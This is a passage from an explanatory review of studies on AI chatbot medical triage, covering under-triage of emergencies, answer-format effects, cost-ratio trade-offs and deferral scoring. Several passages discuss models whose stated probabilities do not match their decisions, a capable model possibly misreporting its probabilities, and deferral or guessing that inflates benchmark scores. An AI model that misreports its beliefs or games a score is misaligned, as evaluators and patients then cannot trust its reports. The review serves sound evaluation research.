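OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies, and its overall rate of over-triage for home-care patients was only slightly higher. A relative's comment did not detectably change its advice. It declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 answers, and all 65 were about patients who had no urgent problem and whose messages gave only symptoms. The comparison rests on the same two emergency scenarios as the original, so it has the same weakness.

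Marimuthu and colleagues compared ChatGPT Health's published answers with those of four small models that anyone can download and run. They used 78 vignettes, including the textbook emergencies and the extra scenarios about suicidal thoughts, but left out the variants.

| Share of all 78 vignettes | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.8% | 7.7% |
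| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 43.6% | 6.4% |

ChatGPT Health's 5.1% under-triage rate is consistent with the 52% because it is a share of all 78 vignettes, only 12 of which were clear emergencies. DeepSeek-R1 under-triaged eight of those 12, and Mistral under-triaged seven.

The instructions also affected the models' accuracy. When Marimuthu and colleagues limited the explanation to two or three sentences, Mistral's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.4%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 50.0% to 29.5%. DeepSeek-R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the limit may have shortened this reasoning.

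In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested models on the records of 16,107 real patients, all adults who had walked into a German emergency department. They compared each model's category on a five-level scale with the one a specialist nurse had chosen. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 and was highest when the instructions took the model through the triage method step by step. The models agreed poorly with the nurses (kappa of 0.30 or less) about whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or an urgent care practice. When the researchers repeated cases, the answers varied substantially in 23% of them.

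This study avoids the problem of tidy invented patients, but its reference standard is weaker because a model that spotted an emergency the nurse had missed would score lower for it. The kappas also don't show whether a model's errors were mostly overestimates or underestimates of urgency.

### Letting models answer in their own words

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment the reviewer had suggested. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, so they instead tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one variant of each of the original 60 vignettes. They also had an AI model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two AI judges converted free-form answers into letters.

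| Message | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free-form | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording | Free-form | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The fairest comparison for the 16.7% is ChatGPT Health's published answers to the same variant, in which it under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes. Four vignettes are far too few to show that the newer models are better.

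Patient-style wording did not make the models worse when they answered with one letter, which counts against the claim that tidy vignettes set a lower limit on errors. Free-form answers raised under-triage of emergencies to 50%, close to the original headline figure. But the judges had scored all of those errors as C, and most of the advice told the patient to be seen the same day. For the ketoacidosis patient without blood results, a typical answer said to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The four-level scale has no category for "today", so this counted as the same mistake as telling the patient to wait two days. When the models were asked for one letter in response to the same message, they chose D every time.

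The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma vignette, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its 25 single-letter answers but in all 25 of its free-form ones. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues initially concluded from this experiment that natural conversation improves triage performance, but they withdrew the general claim after the second study.

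Their physician also disagreed with the reference standard for asthma and thought C was defensible. If the original study had accepted either C or D for that patient, ketoacidosis would have been the only clear emergency, and ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%. The objection is weaker for the version with measurements, because it includes raised carbon dioxide, a recognised warning sign.

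In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three smaller models to find the source of the format effect. They trained simple classifiers to detect from this activity whether a vignette was an emergency. The classifiers worked almost equally well whether the model was about to give a letter or a free-form answer, with AUROCs of 0.95 or more. The clearest differences between the formats appeared when the model chose its answer, so a wrong letter is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the emergency.

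Larger tests show which errors become more common in free-form answers. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined these vignettes with four other collections and tested 12 models on 527 clear cases, about half of them emergencies. Each model answered every case five times by choosing a level and five times in conversation. An AI judge determined the level that each conversational reply conveyed, and the model's most common level in each format counted as its answer.

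| Share of all 527 cases | Choosing a level: over-triaged | Choosing a level: under-triaged | Conversation: over-triaged | Conversation: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.4 was 77.2% accurate in both formats, but its errors were mostly over-triage in one and mostly under-triage in the other. All 12 models over-triaged less in conversation. In emergencies, they often began with a mild suggestion, such as contacting a doctor, and only later listed the reasons to go to hospital. Both a judge and a patient have to decide which part of such a reply is the real advice. Two people who scored a sample of the replies agreed on the triage level only 73% of the time.

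### Do the models ask?

OpenAI's defence depends on the chatbot asking useful questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this with cases in which a patient reveals information in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response could be to ask for more details or to recommend self-care, a routine appointment or urgent care. Eleven models wrote free-form replies, which GPT-5.5 classified.

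When the patient had not yet said enough, the models asked for more information only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on what to do raised that rate to 33.5%. The models' most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment straight away.

With that instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 5 of the 51 urgent cases (9.8%), the lowest rate of any model, and recommended urgent care for 36 of the 218 non-urgent cases (16.5%). A version of Gemini Pro missed 19 urgent cases (37.3%) but recommended urgent care for only 13 non-urgent ones (6.0%). "Urgent" here includes same-day care, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for ChatGPT Health.

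More information improved accuracy. In the half of the test cases that Hua and colleagues made public, average accuracy with the short instruction was 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% at the last stage. That supports OpenAI's argument that testing with a single message understates what a chatbot can do. But the test supplied the extra details whether or not the model had asked for them. A real patient who gets a confident recommendation after the first message may never mention the symptom that would have changed it.

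## Separating what a model knows from how it weighs errors

An error rate counts a mistake the same way whether the model misjudged the risk or weighed the possible errors badly. Suppose two chatbots each tell a woman with worsening asthma to wait, when her risk of an emergency is about 60%. The first refers everyone above 9%, which is a sensible threshold, but it badly underestimates her risk at 5%. The second estimates her risk correctly but refers nobody below 80%, as if an unnecessary referral were four times as bad as a missed emergency.

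The two chatbots need different fixes. Telling the chatbot with the 80% threshold that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral would correct its advice. The chatbot that underestimated the woman's risk needs better medical judgement. Telling it that a missed emergency is 20 times as bad would lower its threshold to 4.8% and send her to hospital, but it would also send everyone else whose risk it estimates at 5%.

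In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (July 2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues used the cases from the ChatGPT Health study to try to tell these two causes apart.

### Recovering a default trade-off

A model's default trade-off is the cost ratio it acts on when nobody specifies one. To find it, Yamin and colleagues gave each case to a model in two separate conversations. In one, they asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care now. They mentioned no costs or decisions, so that the model would not adjust the number to suit a recommendation. In the other, they asked only whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no.

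Here are some invented answers from one model:

| Stated probability of an emergency | Decision |
|---|---|
| 3% | Wait |
| 8% | Wait |
| 15% | Wait |
| 30% | Go |
| 60% | Go |
| 95% | Go |

This model's threshold is between 15% and 30%, so it acts as if a missed emergency were between 2.3 and 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The method doesn't require knowing which patients had true emergencies, because it compares the model's decisions only with the model's own probability estimates.

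Real answers are less tidy. A model may refer one patient at 10% and tell another to wait at 25%, so researchers fit a curve instead of looking for a clean break. The approach comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. For a yes-or-no decision about a patient with stated probability p, it amounts to:

log-odds of referral = p × cost of a missed emergency − (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary referral

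The log-odds of referral are zero, meaning an even chance, at the threshold derived earlier from the cost ratio. A computer searches for the two costs that make the model's actual decisions most likely. If it finds costs of 8 and 2, the ratio is 4, the threshold is 20%, and the model refers a patient with a 50% risk about 95% of the time. Costs of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same ratio and threshold, but the model would refer that patient only 57% of the time. The ratio therefore describes how the model trades off the two errors, and larger costs at the same ratio mean it applies that trade-off more consistently.

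Asking a model for its cost ratio would be simpler but doesn't work well. Yamin and colleagues tried this with four models on four diagnosis tasks. The ratios the models gave predicted 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the fitted ratios predicted 61% to 82%. The fitted ratios had an advantage because they came from those same decisions, but the gap is large for most of the models.

### What 18 configurations did by default

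The triage study covered a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. Yamin and colleagues ran each model at three levels of reasoning (how much it works through a problem before answering), for a total of 18 configurations. The lowest level was little or no reasoning for GPT and DeepSeek but "low" for Claude, so the study has no results for Claude without reasoning.

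The main comparison used 576 of the original 960 messages. It left out the 384 for which the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours. Of the 576 messages, 64 were emergencies.

ChatGPT Health's published answers caught 48% of these emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other model families shown, given no instructions about how to weigh the two errors, caught 94–100%, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. A model with the worst of those figures, 94% and 28%, would still do less harm than ChatGPT Health on these cases if a missed emergency is more than 3.1 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If only 5% of patients were emergencies, that threshold would be 7.4 times.

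All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest that the models differ mostly in how they weigh the two errors, and that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from a high threshold for referral.

The AUROCs are weaker evidence than they look. The 64 emergencies come from the four vignettes about the patients with asthma and ketoacidosis, and the other 512 messages come from 32 vignettes. There are therefore only 128 pairs of an emergency and a non-emergency vignette, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that a model ranked roughly six of them in the wrong order. The result shows that the models could recognise these two patients' emergencies, but it is weak evidence that they would recognise others.

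We also don't know how far the results apply to ChatGPT Health itself. The version the original study tested is no longer publicly available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. Yamin and colleagues compared its published answers with those of every configuration they tested and found the closest match with GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning. This supports using GPT-5-mini as a stand-in, but it can't show how the product's hidden instructions affected its answers.

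ChatGPT Health also fell below GPT-5-mini's trade-off curve. A system that applied a single threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. Changing the cost ratio only moves a system along its curve, so a high threshold for referral can't explain this part of the gap. Yamin and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health may not have followed any consistent cost ratio.

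The default trade-offs varied widely between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, but all gave moderate to strong priority to avoiding missed emergencies. GPT-5-mini's default therefore differed from ChatGPT Health's apparent strong preference for avoiding referrals. The difference could have come from the product's instructions or from the questions, since ChatGPT Health had four options, including a doctor within 24–48 hours, while the other models could answer only yes or no.

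### Telling a model the cost ratio

Yamin and colleagues next added a cost ratio to the question. They used seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. At 1:100, a model should refer only patients with at least a 99% chance of an emergency, and at 100:1 it should refer anyone above about 1%. They then inferred the cost ratio from the model's new decisions and compared it with the one they had stated.

| Configuration | Response to the stated ratio |
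|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at every reasoning level | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with little or no reasoning | Barely changed |
| Both Claude models, at every reasoning level | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes |

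Stating a probability threshold instead of a cost ratio gave similar results.

The Claude models' weak response is sometimes acceptable. At 1:100, a model that follows the instruction tells a patient with a 95% chance of an emergency to stay at home, and many hospitals would prefer a model that sends that patient in anyway. A weak response is harder to defend at 100:1, because a service that chose this ratio for quiet days would miss more emergencies than it intended. The response is also hardest to measure at the extremes. For example, only cases with stated probabilities between about 1% and 9% can be used to tell whether a model is acting on a ratio of 10:1 or 100:1.

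With a stated ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini with reasoning sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital without increasing unnecessary referrals. Lowering a threshold usually increases both correct and unnecessary referrals, so part of the improvement may have come from decisions that better matched the model's own probabilities, as well as from a different trade-off.

An instruction can improve triage without mentioning costs. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed to be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant gave an acceptable answer for 90.0% of the vignettes, the highest score in their study, although they ran this test only once. An evaluator who adds a cost ratio and sees better advice should therefore check that a ratio weighted the other way shifts the advice in the opposite direction.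 The range of ratios Yamin and colleagues used allows this check.

They describe their wording as the kind of ordinary guidance a clinic might give, but the prompt they printed is more technical. In it, they list a numerical cost for each error, tell the model it has training in decision analysis, and ask it to minimise the expected cost. A hospital that only asked a chatbot to be cautious might get a different response.

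### Counting the ambiguous cases as emergencies

In a second analysis, Yamin and colleagues used all 960 original messages and 288 additional ones. This time they counted a case as an emergency if the physicians had accepted the emergency department as one of two reasonable answers.

| | Ambiguous cases left out | Ambiguous cases counted as emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 576 | 1,248 |
| Emergencies | 64 (11%) | 640 (51%) |
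| Separate emergency vignettes | 4 | 40 |
| AUROC, with high reasoning | 0.95–0.99 | 0.88–0.94 |

The lower AUROCs are expected, since a patient whom physicians would accept sending either way is harder to tell apart from a non-emergency. But the second analysis is better evidence that the models can rank patients, because it has ten times as many emergency vignettes. The larger set also gave more data for recovering the cost ratios, which did not depend on the physicians' answers.

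Sensitivity is harder to interpret in the second analysis because only 192 of the 640 emergencies were clear. For the other 448, the physicians had also accepted seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, so a system that always gave an acceptable answer could have a sensitivity anywhere from 30% to 100%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 8% as evidence of a strong preference for conserving resources. (It attributes these figures to GPT-5-mini, but the matching figures for the smaller set are ChatGPT Health's.) But many patients in the 58% of emergencies counted as missed may have received advice that the physicians considered reasonable.

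The same problem affects the benefit of stating a cost ratio. With a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini sent roughly 30% more of these emergencies to hospital and only slightly more of the non-emergencies. Some of the extra patients could have seen a doctor the next day and would take up scarce places in a full hospital, yet this analysis counts them all as successes. Reporting the ambiguous cases separately, with the share that each system sent to the emergency department, would be clearer.

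### Does the stated probability drive the decision?

Recovering a cost ratio makes sense only if the probability a model states is close to the one its decision depends on. As a check, Yamin and colleagues applied each model's recovered threshold to its stated probabilities, and this predicted the model's decisions in roughly 80% to 100% of cases. The check is easy to pass if the model states probabilities near 0% or 100% for many patients, because almost any threshold then predicts its decisions.

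Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. For example, a model might give many patients a 30% risk of heart disease, then diagnose only some of them. If the 30% reflects everything the model has inferred about their risk, the diagnosed patients should be no more likely to have the disease than the others. If they are more likely to have it, the decision drew on information that the stated probability left out.

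They tried this with four models on four sets of medical cases, and the decision carried extra information in all 16 combinations, though usually only a little. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout, a smaller model. Passing the test would not have proved that the stated probabilities were sincere, since a sufficiently capable model could misreport them and still pass.

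Later work on newer models is more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as an estimate based on all the remaining answers. The stated probability was much less useful for weak models.

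Their study also suggests a harmless reason why a model's probability and decision might not match. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. When researchers ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, a model may therefore reason its way to 20% in one and 40% in the other. The mismatch would then come from ordinary variation rather than a hidden belief, and asking each question several times and averaging the answers would reduce it.

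Asking both questions in the same conversation can change how the model weighs errors. When Yamin and colleagues included a model's own earlier probability in the question, its decisions became more consistent, and a fitted cost ratio predicted 85% to 100% of them. But the ratio also changed. A hospital that adds a risk estimate to a chatbot's instructions may therefore change how the chatbot weighs errors, and would need to measure this again.

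Most of the models in the triage study also stated poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 5% risk of an emergency to each patient in a group where 20% have one. At a cost ratio of 10, it should refer anyone whose risk is above 9%, so it tells them all to wait. Its recovered cost ratio would be exactly 10, as instructed, but the patients should have gone to hospital because their actual risk was 20%.

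Yamin and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require better probabilities. A hospital would have clinicians review a sample of local cases, choose a cost ratio, and find the threshold on the model's own scale that minimizes errors weighted by that ratio. In this example that threshold would be below 5%. The method works as long as the model ranks patients well and its calibration errors stay the same, so the hospital would have to repeat the process periodically. Yamin and colleagues chose their best thresholds on the same cases they used to show the results, so the method would probably make more errors on new patients.

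### Models that ignore or misapply the costs

Other researchers have found that language models often fail to follow a stated cost ratio. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (September 2026), Liu, Ding and colleagues tested two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. Each model classified 768 women from a public diabetes dataset as high or low risk. The researchers stated 11 cost ratios from 1:20 to 20:1 and worded the instruction in three equivalent ways. With four models, this gave 12 combinations of model and wording.

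With no stated costs, all four models leaned towards "high". Llama-3.1-70B, for example, flagged 93% of the women with diabetes and 53% of the others.

The main test varied how much worse one error was than the other. Changing a missed case from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm should make "high" more likely, and making the same change for a false alarm should make it less likely. Only 2 of the 12 combinations passed, both using larger models with the original wording. Both models failed when the instruction was reworded, for instance to describe a missed diagnosis as a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". In many of the failing combinations, the likelihood of "high" moved in the same direction whichever error became worse, as if only the size of the number mattered.

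Liu and colleagues also used simple classifiers to look for the relevant information in the models' internal activity. One predicted a patient's risk with an AUROC of about 0.83, as good as standard statistical methods achieve on this dataset. Another identified which error the model had been instructed to treat as worse. The models therefore contained both pieces of information but did not reliably combine them into a decision. These results do not show which internal activity caused the decisions.

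This seems to contradict the triage study, in which most models adjusted their decisions to the costs, probably because the models differ. Liu and colleagues used older models and took the first word of each response as the answer, with no reasoning beforehand. In the triage study, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also barely responded to the costs when they had little or no reasoning. Smolin and Wilder found the same pattern when they expressed one decision as a probability threshold, a pair of error costs or a bet. Weaker models acted on different thresholds depending on the wording, and often bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, came closest to the given threshold in all three versions.

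Training can also help. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues worked with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 cases from 20 datasets in areas such as finance, education and medicine, and presented each case with five pairs of costs in eight ways. In one case, a college must decide whether to support a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the risk of dropping out is above 9%.

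When the untrained models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply, so the mismatch can't be explained by asking for the two in separate conversations. The costs of errors also changed the stated probabilities, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would, although the evidence about the student or patient was the same. A model that raises its estimate of the risk because the stakes are high has mixed what it knows with how it weighs errors, which this method tries to separate.

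The researchers then trained each model to repeat the probability it had given before it saw any costs, and to choose the action that followed from it. For three of the models, training with written reasoning reduced contradictory decisions to under 2% when the costs appeared in a familiar form. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When the models answered directly, 16% to 43% of decisions were still wrong if the costs were described in a way not used in training.

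They also trained models to notice when one or both costs were missing. Untrained models that answered directly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%. This matters for triage because patients almost never tell a chatbot how they weigh the two errors.

None of this training made the models better at estimating risk. It used each model's own probabilities as targets, whether or not they were accurate, so a trained model can correctly apply a cost ratio to a bad estimate.

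### When the answer format causes the error

A model can also make a good estimate and weigh errors sensibly but still give the wrong answer because of the format it has to answer in. Fraile Navarro and colleagues, whose classifiers could detect an emergency from three small models' internal activity, found examples of this. When each level of care had its original letter, Gemma 3 4B answered 55.0% of the vignettes acceptably. When the researchers shuffled the letters, the figure rose to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% for free-form answers. Neither medical knowledge nor a cost ratio explains this difference.

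The format affected models differently. Gemma 3 12B did 10 percentage points worse with free-form answers than with letters, and shuffling the letters made little difference to its performance.

The internal evidence is less clear. The signal that a patient was an emergency had weakened by the time a model was about to choose a letter. The classifiers' AUROC fell from at least 0.95 to 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.53, barely better than chance, in Qwen3-8B. But it fell by about as much when the model was about to write a free-form answer, so the weakening alone can't explain the difference between formats. Other signals differed by format at that point, and they mostly concerned the answer options rather than the patient. When the researchers altered some of this activity directly, at most 2 of 60 answers changed, so they don't claim to have found the cause.

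The studies all find that language models often contain better information about a patient's risk than their advice suggests, but they explain the gap differently, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. Developers should state a cost ratio if the cause is the model's default trade-off between errors. If the cause is the answer format, a cost ratio might appear to help only because it pushes every answer towards the emergency department, including answers for patients who could safely wait.

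To separate these explanations, researchers could give a model the same vignettes as a yes-or-no question, as a choice of four levels and as a free-form conversation, each with and without a stated cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues varied the costs but used only yes-or-no questions, while Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied the format but stated no costs. The experiment would also need many new emergency cases, because both teams' results for clear emergencies rely heavily on the same patients with asthma and ketoacidosis.

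## Scoring systems that may refuse, abstain or defer

Most of the systems described so far had to either send a patient to hospital or tell her to wait. In practice, a triage system can often pass the case to a nurse instead, and a chatbot can often answer "I don't know". Being able to defer or abstain makes scores easier to inflate, because a system can avoid errors by not deciding.

### When a human review is worth its cost

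Count an unnecessary referral as 1, a missed emergency as R (the cost ratio) and a human review as h. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If a patient has a probability p of an emergency, telling her to wait has an expected cost of p × R, referring her costs 1 − p, and deferring to the reviewer costs h. Deferring is cheapest when p lies between two thresholds:

lower threshold = h ÷ R

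upper threshold = 1 − h

Suppose a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and five reviews are as bad as one unnecessary referral, so h is 0.2. The thresholds are then 2% and 80%.

| Probability of an emergency | Cost of waiting | Cost of referral | Cost of review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Wait |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Review |
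| 90% | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Refer |

Without a reviewer, the single threshold would be 9%, and the patient with a 5% risk would have to wait. As the review cost h rises, the two thresholds move towards 9%, and they meet there when h reaches 0.91. Above that, no patient is worth reviewing. h could easily be that high after an earthquake, when the only free nurse has a hundred other people to see.

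Chow published a version of this rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two errors of equal cost, where a review cost of 0.2 gives thresholds of 20% and 80%. Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 10 therefore moves only the lower threshold.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which changes both thresholds. If the nurse catches 90% of emergencies and needlessly refers 5% of other patients, the lower threshold rises slightly, to 2.8%, but the upper one falls from 80% to 38%. A patient with a 60% risk should now go straight to hospital, because the nurse might miss an emergency and send her home.

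Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns against using it when confidence scores are only estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative, finding the two points on the trade-off curve that together give the lowest total cost. For this method, a system has to rank patients well, but its probabilities don't have to be accurate.

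### CRS-Triage

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency department patients into five levels of urgency and defers when its confidence is low. The system makes one prediction from measurements such as heart rate and another from a brief note on why the patient came. Its confidence depends partly on how complete the measurements are, how well the two predictions agree, and how far the most likely level is ahead of the second. The team tested the system on two collections of American hospital records, MIMIC-IV-ED and MC-MED.

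Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides itself. At full coverage on MC-MED, CRS-Triage under-triaged 11.2% of patients and over-triaged 16.3%, for a total error rate of 27.5%. At 80% coverage, it under-triaged 5.3% of the patients it kept and its total error rate was 17.1%. On MIMIC-IV-ED, the total error rate at full coverage was 24.7%, and under-triage fell from 9.6% at full coverage to 4.7% at 80%. (The paper doesn't state the denominators, but the figures fit shares of all the patients the system decided.)

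For every 1,000 MC-MED patients, CRS-Triage would make 275 errors if it triaged them all. At 80% coverage, it would defer 200 patients and make 137 errors among the other 800. The remaining 138 errors are among the deferred patients, so it would have been wrong about 69% of them. This is good evidence that it tends to defer the cases it would get wrong. But somebody still has to triage those 200 patients, and the study can't measure how well a nurse would do it, because the reference standard is the level that hospital staff assigned at the time.

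Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how much a review counts relative to an error. If an under-triage error is three times as bad as an over-triage error and the reviewer is always right, deferring those 200 patients is worthwhile as long as each review counts as less than about 1.4 over-triage errors. If the reviewer makes half as many errors of each kind as the system would have made, the limit falls to about 0.7 over-triage errors.

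Qiang and colleagues also varied the penalty for under-triage during training, relative to the penalty for over-triage. These are the results at full coverage.

| Penalty ratio | MIMIC-IV-ED: under-triaged | MIMIC-IV-ED: over-triaged | MC-MED: under-triaged | MC-MED: over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 16.3% |
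| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 19.8% |

A ratio of 3 was chosen as a practical compromise. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds about two over-triage errors for each under-triage error it prevents, so a hospital that considers under-triage more than about twice as bad as over-triage should prefer 5. This count ignores how many triage levels each error is off by.

### Deciding early for about half of users

A decision model gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, which makes it easy to set thresholds. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 such models on 233 invented cases and 10,000 real ones. The best models triaged 72.1% of the invented cases correctly and agreed with an existing triage algorithm on 56.1% of the real ones.

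The models did better at recognising emergencies early. Using only demographic details, the main complaint, risk factors and answers about warning signs, the best model ranked cases with an AUROC of 0.87. With an error margin of 5%, it could decide for about half of users whether they had an emergency. Bontrup concludes that such models should not replace existing triage software but could shorten its questionnaires. Deferring here means asking the user more questions, which costs far less than a nurse's time, so a model that decides for only half of users could still be useful.

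The right margin depends on the setting. If a single margin covers both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, and only 5% of users have emergencies, a system can meet it by telling everybody to wait. Setting a separate margin for each kind of error would prevent this.

The probabilities can also shift with the wording of the question. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several decision models counted urgent but stable patients among those needing immediate care, although the reference standard included only patients who needed resuscitation. Spelling out the difference in the question raised accuracy by 15 to 25 percentage points. Developers therefore need to set thresholds with the exact question wording that the finished product will use.

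Language models that can wait for more information often don't wait long enough. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) let models either choose an urgency level or read more of a conversation with a patient. Most models chose after a quarter or half of the conversation. Three expert clinicians, who judged 50 of the same conversations, tended to wait longer.

### How deferral can flatter a score

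*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports on an AI system that diagnosed 86.5% of hospital patients correctly. When it kept only the cases it was confident about, 49.7% of the total, its accuracy rose to 98.4%. It had diagnosed about 75% of the remaining cases correctly, and a doctor would now have to diagnose all of them. A competing system that diagnosed 90% of all patients correctly would be better at diagnosis, but would look worse if its accuracy were compared with the 98.4%.

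Sensitivity can be even more misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are emergencies. A system defers 200 patients, including 45 of the emergencies, and sends the other five emergencies to hospital. Its sensitivity on the cases it decided is 100%, but it has sent only 10% of all the emergencies to hospital. The other 45 are waiting for a reviewer, and some may deteriorate before one is free.

Coverage figures also depend on what counts as a decision. *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (2026) looked at automatic checks on software that outlines parts of the body on medical scans. One check passed 38.4% of the outlines without human review, but more than three-quarters of these were empty because the software had drawn nothing. When the researchers sent every empty outline to a person, coverage fell to 9.0% with the same software and threshold.

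Evaluators should report the system's errors at full coverage, where it decides every case, as well as at the chosen coverage, and count how many emergencies it deferred. A fair comparison also needs the errors of the people who review deferred cases and the cost of their time, because patients depend on the decisions of both the system and the reviewers.

### Charging for wrong answers

Most tests of factual knowledge give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that this is one reason language models keep making confident false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

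They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the confidence target t. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2), and at 90% it loses 9. A model that is 80% sure should answer at the 75% target, where its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and abstain at the 90% target, where answering would lose 1 point on average.

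This is the deferral rule on a different scale. At the 75% target, "I don't know" scores 1 point lower than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 4 points lower, so a model should abstain when its chance of being wrong is above one in four. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of AI systems that simulate users, applies the same rule to the choice between relying on a simulated result and referring the question to people.

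Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty for a wrong answer should ideally reflect the harm it does, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. They think even a somewhat arbitrary penalty is useful if the instructions state it. A single penalty still treats all wrong answers alike, as accuracy does.

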